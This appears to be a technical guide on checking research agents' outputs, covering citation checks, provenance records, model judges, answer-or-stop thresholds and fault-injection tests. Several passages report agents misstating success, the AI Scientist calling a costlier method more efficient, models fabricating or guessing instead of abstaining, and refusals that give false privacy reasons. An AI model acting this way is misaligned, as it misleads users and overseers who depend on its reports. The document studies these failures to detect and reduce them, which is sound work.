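Here *v*(*c*, *s*) is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly source *s* supports claim *c*, and *τ* is a threshold that depends on the field. Suppose a profile of Corvane makes 12 claims, 11 of which have one citation each. Coverage is 11/12, or 92%. If seven of the 11 sources support their claims, soundness is 64%. A pipeline needs both measures, because an agent could raise soundness by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

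Rasheed and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the usual way of finding sources, which is to use search tools that compare meaning numerically. These tools return passages on the same topic as the claim. Passages that support the claim and passages that refute it both look relevant because they mention the same things.

Several audits suggest that this gap is wide. Rasheed and colleagues cite DeepTRACE, an audit in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across research systems. Zhou cites a test of Kosmos, an agent that links every statement in its reports to an analysis or a paper. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of 102 such statements accurate, so about one in five was wrong despite having a link.

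In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial research agents write reports on whether shares in 25 large American companies were worth buying, and compared them with reports by professional analysts. GPT-5 split each report into single claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the text of the page it cited. The benchmark distinguishes between claims that are missing from the cited source and claims that nobody outside can verify. Haque and colleagues conclude that the agents' reports fall short of the professional ones in credibility, quality and forecast accuracy.

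A failed fetch can also affect the checker. In their method, when the program could not extract a cited page, a third model, GPT-4o, searched the web for the source. That model could find a newer version, a different page, or nothing. Even a page that loads on the day of the audit may differ from what the agent received. A pipeline avoids both problems by checking claims against the copy in its own record, but an outside auditor has only the finished report.

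### What W3C PROV records and omits

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a standard model for provenance called PROV, which describes the history of any digital object in terms of entities, activities and agents. For the Corvane report, the downloaded PDF and the finished profile would be entities, the fetch and the writing would be activities, and the pipeline would be the agent responsible.

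A PROV record can show that the pipeline used the PDF to produce the profile. Rasheed and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which passage supports which sentence, or whether the passage supports it at all. The record would be the same whether the profile gave the right figure or an invented one.

One proposal is to add a graph that connects each claim to its sources. Each source entry would hold the address, an excerpt and the retrieval time. Each link would have a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links would have a strength. The graph would also contain the reasoning steps between source and claim.

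Code can write the source entries, but a model has to supply the reasoning steps and judge most of the links. If the model that wrote the text also supplies the reasoning steps, it could invent plausible reasoning for a made-up figure as easily as it made up the figure. An auditor should therefore treat the reasoning steps as claims to check, and have a different model score the links.

### From claims to a conclusion

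Even if every claim has good support, the conclusion may not follow. Rasheed and colleagues describe a report by the AI Scientist, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers. Its task was to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. The new method raised accuracy but required 23% more computation, and the report still presented it as an improvement in efficiency. All the measurements in the report could have passed a check of its numbers.

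A coverage check has to start from what the conclusion asserts.

```
covers(conclusion, supported_claims, record):
    parts = everything the conclusion asserts           # a model lists these
    for each part:
        require a supported claim about the same company,
        quantity, year and scope
    for each source that contradicts a part:
        require the report to mention it
    if the conclusion gives a total, a ranking or a "latest" value,
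    or asserts that something is absent:
        require sources that the record marks as complete
```

For the AI Scientist's report, "cheaper to train" would be one part, and no supported claim about cost would match it. The rule about contradictions follows another measure that Rasheed and colleagues propose, the share of real conflicts between sources that a report discloses. If the national register and the annual report give different figures for Corvane, the user should see both. The agent can disclose this conflict only if the pipeline fetched both sources.

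The last rule applies to conclusions about a whole source, which depend on material the agent may not have seen. It works only if the fetch tool has recorded the expected and received numbers of rows, pages or bytes.

### Model judges of false success

Developers can also have a second model check an agent's finished work for claims of success that the work doesn't support. Having the agent review its own work is a weaker check. Zhou cites a study of 800 agent runs in which the most common failure, found in 82.5% of the analyses, was that the agent identified a flaw in its own work and then reported the unrevised conclusion. Using a second model doesn't solve that problem unless code enforces its verdict.

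The planted-defect experiment in the astrophysics pipeline shows most clearly how such judges err. The reviewing model judges analysis tools, not research reports, but some of the defects, including tests that check nothing and hard-coded results, closely resemble false success. Of the 65 defects, 47 passed the automatic checks. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 46 of those 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes.

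Eight models in the same role detected between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and falsely rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three GPT models found the most defects and made the most false rejections. They also gave different verdicts when the same sound code was resubmitted. Most of their objections were to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests, so "false" is slightly too strong a word.

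Rejections are less reliable when bad work is rare. If 20 of every 100 submissions had a serious defect, a judge that performed as GPT-5.6 Sol did here would reject about 20 bad submissions and 46 good ones. About 70% of its rejections would be mistaken. That error rate is acceptable when the agent can revise and resubmit, as in the astrophysics pipeline, but it is too high for a rejection to end a research task.

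The choice of judge matters as much for reports. Haque and colleagues compared model judges with financial experts on the quality of agents' reports. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 80.0% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31.2%. The grades concerned coherence and depth, not honesty, and came from only eight companies, but they still show that a developer can't assume one strong model will judge as another does.

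### A traced answer can still be wrong

All these checks compare the answer with the record. If the record holds the wrong content, a false answer can agree with it perfectly.

The $32,000 revenue total passes provenance checks even though it was computed from half a sales table. The file exists, this run opened it, and its hash matches. Each row appears in the stored content, and a recorded calculation produces the sum. A judge that reads the rows would also accept the total.

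A subsidiary's report filed under Corvane's name causes a similar problem. The passage may read "the company emitted 1.2 million tonnes in 2025", which matches the claim exactly, even though "the company" is the subsidiary. Checking the claim against a second source would probably expose the error, unless that source's figure came from the same document.

Faulty tools also produce wrong numbers that can be traced to their source. Zhou notes that provenance enforcement establishes where a number came from, not whether it is correct. The astrophysics pipeline contained a human-written helper program that dropped the data from one of the telescope's three detectors and combined uncertainties wrongly. Its numbers would have met every provenance rule. A human noticed the fault, and the coding agent repaired it.

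Provenance checks are best at catching what the model adds, such as an invented address, a figure from memory or a quotation that no page contains. They can't make up for a pipeline that accepted a truncated file or the wrong document. The pipeline has to catch those errors when the content arrives and keep a record of any doubt about it. If the parser extracted only 40 of a report's 120 pages, that fact should stay attached to every passage from the report, so that code can block a total or a claim that the report omits something when it rests on those passages.

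## What stopping costs compared with fabricating

After its checks have run, a pipeline may still have an answer that is probably right but not certain. For example, the only copy of a report may be incomplete, or the figure may come from a single news article. Whether the user should get that answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When an answer is worth the risk

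Let *V* be the value of a correct answer, *L* the loss from a wrong answer that the user doesn't detect, and *S* the cost of an honest stop. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while stopping is worth −*S*. Answering is better when

*p* > (*L* − *S*) / (*V* + *L*)

Suppose a company needs Corvane's emissions for a regulatory filing. A correct figure earns 1 point. A wrong one loses 9, because someone will have to find the error and correct the filing. Stopping loses 0.5, because an employee has to look the figure up. The threshold for answering is then 8.5/10, or 0.85. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is below the threshold and would lose 1 point on average, twice as much as stopping.

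Now suppose an analyst only wants to decide which of a dozen cement companies to read about first. The penalty is 0.5 for a wrong figure, which only changes the reading order, and 0.25 for stopping. The threshold falls to 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, so even a poor guess is worth having. If stopping carries the same penalty as an undetected error, the threshold is zero and the agent should always answer.

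Developers will find it hard to measure exactly how much harm a stop does, but the exact figure matters little when errors do a lot of harm. For the filing, doubling *S* from 0.5 to 1 lowers the threshold only from 0.85 to 0.80.

Estimating *p* is harder. A model's own confidence is a doubtful guide, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains. Models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text, meaning that answers they rate at 70% are right about 70% of the time, but later training can undo this. A developer can instead group past answers by the state of the evidence and have someone check a sample. If answers that relied on a partly parsed report were right in 70 of 100 cases, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate for the next such answer, and the filing should leave that answer out.

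### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose a similar rule for testing models. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer would score 1 point, "I don't know" would score 0, and a mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the decision above with *V* = 1, *S* = 0 and *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), and the threshold works out at *t*:

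*L* / (1 + *L*) = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] / [1 / (1 − *t*)] = *t*

A confidence target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The filing also has a penalty of 9, and its threshold is 0.85 instead of 0.9 only because stopping is also penalized.

Most tests use no penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *L* and *S* are then both zero, which makes the threshold zero too.

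Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 9 | 60 | −260 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the guessing model looks better. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few special tests for false statements will help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding them. They want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty. They make the same case against scoring by accuracy in a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

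Tests of research agents can have the same flaw. In one such test, Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer, and it got 114 questions right and 170 wrong. If stopping does no harm, forcing those answers is worthwhile only when an undetected error does less than 114/170, or about two-thirds, as much harm as a correct answer does good.

According to Kalai and colleagues, the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it does, but designers of a general benchmark can't know that harm because it varies with the application and the user. The developer of a single pipeline can estimate it more easily. For example, a company that produces supplier reports can estimate what a wrong figure costs it and score its pipeline accordingly.

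### How well models abstain

Published tests suggest that models won't apply such a threshold reliably by themselves. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions they shouldn't have answered definitively, including some with missing details, false premises or recently changed answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. The reasoning-trained models often filled in the missing details and gave a firm answer even after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning.

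The models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. The pattern of reasoning still matters because it shows that a model can detect a problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize, to some extent, whether a question can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't.

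*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that should make the agent decline or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing score zero, and choosing at random whether to act can't score above 25%.

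The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. For pairs with a tool failure, the pass rate averaged about 56% and ranged from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 49.2% of these, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to how a model handles a broken tool. Pairs with conflicting evidence were the hardest, with a pass rate of 28%.

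In the categories where the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had received a tool result showing the problem, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented them.

Agents also did not become more careful when more was at stake, which is when *L* in the threshold is higher. A judging model classed 63.0% of responses as refusals on tasks that would have changed something, such as sending money, and 62.0% on tasks that only involved providing information. A developer who wants caution to depend on the stakes will probably have to set the threshold in code.

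The test found no general tendency for models to get better at abstaining as they became more capable. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models became better at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining. The evidence is limited because each model attempted each task once, a program generated the tasks, and the models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

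### When an answer from memory beats a stop

A model's memory is sometimes good enough to help. In the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, agents whose search had reported a failure could be right only from memory. When they answered anyway, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 49% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 45% and Haiku 4.5 30%. The true rates are probably a little higher, because the scoring was strict. All three are still far below the 85% needed for the regulatory filing, so a pipeline shouldn't present such an answer as a finding in that filing.

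A label such as "from memory, unverified" changes the calculation because it invites the user to check the answer. Suppose the user always does. A correct answer is then worth less, say 0.6, since the user still has to find a source but knows what to look for. A wrong answer loses 0.8, which is the 0.5 lost by stopping plus some wasted time. The threshold for answering falls to 0.3/1.4, or 0.21. Answers from all three Claude models would then be worth showing, but not those from the small models that Zhang and colleagues forced to answer, which were right 15 to 17% of the time.

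That conclusion depends heavily on whether users check the answer. If one user in ten copies the figure into the filing without checking, the average value of a correct answer becomes 0.64 and the average loss from a wrong one becomes 1.62. The threshold rises to about 0.50, and even Opus's answer is no longer clearly worth showing. An answer from memory is therefore better suited to a conversation with someone who will check it than to a report that is passed between several people.

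How often a model errs also depends on the type of fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their result covers arbitrary facts like these, which have no pattern a model could learn. Models seldom err on facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but it can't supply a fact the model never properly learned.

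By this reasoning, an answer from memory, labelled as such, serves the user better than a stop when the fact is old and widely known, the user can check it, and the sources may be down for some time. One example is the year a well-known treaty came into force. A memory answer would not be better than a stop for Corvane's 2025 emissions, even if the model happened to remember the right figure from a single news item, because neither the user nor the pipeline could tell that memory from a guess.

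An answer from memory must not carry citations. A citation implies that the agent found the figure on the cited page, so it contradicts the label and discourages the check that made the answer worth giving. Code can enforce this by removing every citation from an answer when the retrieval record holds no usable content for the question. If a source becomes available later, the pipeline can search it for the remembered figure and, if the figure is there, replace the answer with a sourced one.

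### The price of a false stop

A false stop costs *V* + *S*, because the user loses a correct answer and also has to deal with the stop. Preventing a fabrication saves *L* − *S*, because the user gets a stop instead of an undetected error. A check that ends the task is therefore worth having if, for each fabrication it prevents, it causes fewer false stops than

(*L* − *S*) / (*V* + *S*)

For the filing, the ratio is 8.5/1.5, or about 5.7, so the check is worthwhile even if it causes five false stops for each fabrication it prevents. For the analyst's reading list, the ratio is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the check is worthwhile only if it prevents more than five fabrications for each false stop.

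The early monitor that Kaynar and colleagues abandoned vetoed 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. If those vetoes had ended the task, and users would not have detected the wrong answers, the monitor would have saved 332.5 points under the filing's point values but lost about 37 under the reading list's.

False stops could also drive users away. Nobody appears to have published data on how people respond when a research agent stops often. The nearest work is on chatbots that deny requests, such as a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues that Sethi and colleagues cite. A developer can still estimate how much users' responses would matter. Suppose some users who meet a stop turn to a chatbot that has no sources and is right half the time. Under the filing's point values, each of them loses 4 points on average. If one user in ten does this, the average loss from a stop rises from 0.5 to 0.85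 points, and the threshold for answering falls only from 0.85 to about 0.82. If half of them do, the threshold falls to about 0.68.

The developer can then find out which case applies by recording whether users ask the same question again, open a listed source or leave after a stop. If many leave, making the stops more useful may help more than lowering the threshold.

### Refusals with a false reason

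A refusal that misstates why the agent stopped does more harm than an honest stop because it discourages the user from trying again, and the people who run the pipeline may take it as proof that their safeguards work.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested whether safety wording in a prompt makes such refusals more common. Four models, all now old, received routine requests, such as for the status of a support ticket or a patient's allergy history. The tools returned empty, null, malformed or truncated data with a success code. With a plain prompt, one of 396 valid responses was an unfaithful refusal. The number rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%) when Singh added an instruction to "always prioritize user privacy and data security" and not to share restricted or confidential information.

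Nine of the 15 were about medical records, and the rest concerned contracts, user profiles and staff records. None involved financial or inventory tools. In one of the 15, the model said it couldn't provide a patient's allergies "due to privacy and security protocols", although no rule covered that record and the tool had returned nothing.

Some of these refusals are arguably a fair reading of the added instruction, since medical records are usually confidential. They still mislead the user, because the model had requested the record, received no usable data, and didn't say so. Singh suggests that safety wording replaces one false response with another, but reports the fabrication rate only for the plain prompt, so the net effect on honesty is unclear. That rate, 56.6%, also uses a broader definition of fabrication than most, counting responses such as "there is no profile data available",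 which a user might take as a report of failure.

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by writing prompts that state who may see which records instead of appealing to privacy in general. They can also look for refusals that don't match the retrieval record. Singh proposes flagging a response that contains words such as "privacy" or "restricted" when the tool returned empty or malformed data. This check missed the one unfaithful refusal under the plain prompt, because the model had cited the limits of its functions instead. Having code write the failure report, rather than the model, avoids the problem.

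Graders can also overcount unfaithful refusals. In the lookup test by Sethi and colleagues, a human annotator checked ten refusals that the grading model had flagged as unfaithful on questions outside the tool's scope, and disagreed with the flag every time.

### A failure report the user can act on

An honest failure message can also be nearly useless. In one response that Singh classes as honest, the model told the user that it couldn't retrieve a profile and that the data might be unavailable or the user ID incorrect. The user can't tell from this whether to correct the ID, wait or call support. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs where the agent should have abstained, it didn't act, but it also didn't tell the user.

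A good report tells the user how to get the answer another way. For Corvane, it could look like this:

```
NO ANSWER: Corvane Cement, greenhouse-gas emissions, 2025

Most likely source
  Annual report, page 61 (according to its contents list)
  The copy received stops at page 40. Open the full PDF.

Other places to look
  Company's sustainability page   timed out at 14:05, next try at 15:05
  National emissions register     refuses automated visitors, try a browser
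  Commercial data provider        requires a login

Searched without success
  Public emissions database       no 2025 record for "Corvane"

Related figure
  2024 emissions: 3.8 million tonnes (annual report)

Run number for support: 20817
```

The user can see from the first line whether there is an answer, so someone who reads nothing else won't mistake the 2024 figure for the missing one. The sources appear in order of how likely they are to help. The user can tell from the time beside the timeout when to come back, and the support team can use the run number to find the full retrieval record.

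Each typed outcome suggests a different next step, so code can fill in most of the report from a template.

| Outcome | What the user needs to know | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Which name, year and database the search covered | Correct the name or try a wider database |
| Denied | Whether the site wants a login or blocks automated visitors | Log in, or open the page in a browser |
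| Transient error | When the last attempt took place | Try again later |
| Unreadable | Which part of the document arrived | Open or upload the original |

The report should leave technical details that only developers need to the retrieval record. It should never print access keys or internal addresses that may appear in raw error messages.

The user should also be able to respond to the failure report. If the company has an account with the data provider, an employee could download the page and upload it. The pipeline could then continue from the question where it stopped instead of starting again, so stopping would lose less time.

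### Measuring both errors

A pipeline that never fabricates is easy to build. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain, and a program that abstains on every question makes no false claims. Reporting only the fabrication rate could therefore make a useless pipeline look perfect, so developers should report the false-stop rate with it.

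The developer can measure both by deliberately breaking sources. The developer first collects questions like those users ask, with answers a person has confirmed, and saves the pages that contain the answers. The test replays the saved pages, so changes to the live websites can't affect the result. Each question needs at least three runs.

| Run | Correct response | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|
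| All sources work | The right answer | False stops and wrong answers |
| One source fails, but another has the answer | The right answer from the other source | False stops and fabrications |
| Every source of the answer fails | An honest failure | Fabrications and unfaithful refusals |

A stop in the second run is a false stop even though a source failed, because the pipeline could still have found the answer. The most important fabrication rate comes from the third run, where no correct answer is available. In that run, an unlabeled answer counts as a fabrication even if it matches the truth.

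It is harder to tell that an agent answered from memory when its sources can be fetched. The developer can check by changing a figure in the saved page, such as Corvane's emissions from 3.5 to 3.7 million tonnes. An agent that still reports 3.5 didn't get the figure from the page.

The test faults should resemble those in production. A pipeline's retrieval record shows how often it meets timeouts, login pages and truncated files, and the test can use the same mix. The test also needs enough faults of each type to measure them separately, because an average can hide the fact that a pipeline handles timeouts perfectly but treats every truncated file as complete.

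The test should also confirm that each fault occurred. In 118 of the 2,100 fault-injection runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Counting such runs as successes would make a pipeline look more robust than it is.

To choose between two versions of a pipeline, the developer also needs to know how often evidence is missing. Suppose a cautious version fabricates in 1% of tasks with missing evidence and falsely stops in 20% of tasks with sound evidence, while a bolder version fabricates in 5% and falsely stops in 3%. The table gives the total value of 100 tasks at the filing's prices, assuming that all other responses are correct.

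| Tasks with missing evidence | Cautious version | Bolder version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 1.5 |

When only one task in ten lacks evidence, the bolder version wins easily, even with a fabrication weighted nine times as heavily as a correct answer, because the cautious version's false stops add up over the many tasks with sound evidence. The cautious version would overtake it only if a fabrication were weighted about 58 times as heavily. When half the tasks lack evidence, the cautious version is slightly ahead at the nine-to-one weighting.

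Finally, a small test can't show that fabrication is rare. If the true rate is *x*, the chance of seeing no fabrications in 300 independent runs is (1 − *x*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*x* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

If a developer sees no fabrications in 300 runs where sources can't be fetched, they can claim with 95% confidence only that the fabrication rate in such runs is below about 1%. Bringing that bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs without a fabrication.

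The runs also have to be independent, and runs of questions that share a tool or a template usually aren't. Sethi and colleagues allowed for this in the 95% interval for their 14.10% dishonesty rate. Their 688 items came from 16 fictional systems, and the interval ran from 8.05% to 20.75%. If the items had been independent, it would have run from about 11.5% to 16.7%. The 688 items were about as informative as 115 independent ones. Similarly, running 30 questions ten times each may give a developer little more information than running them once.
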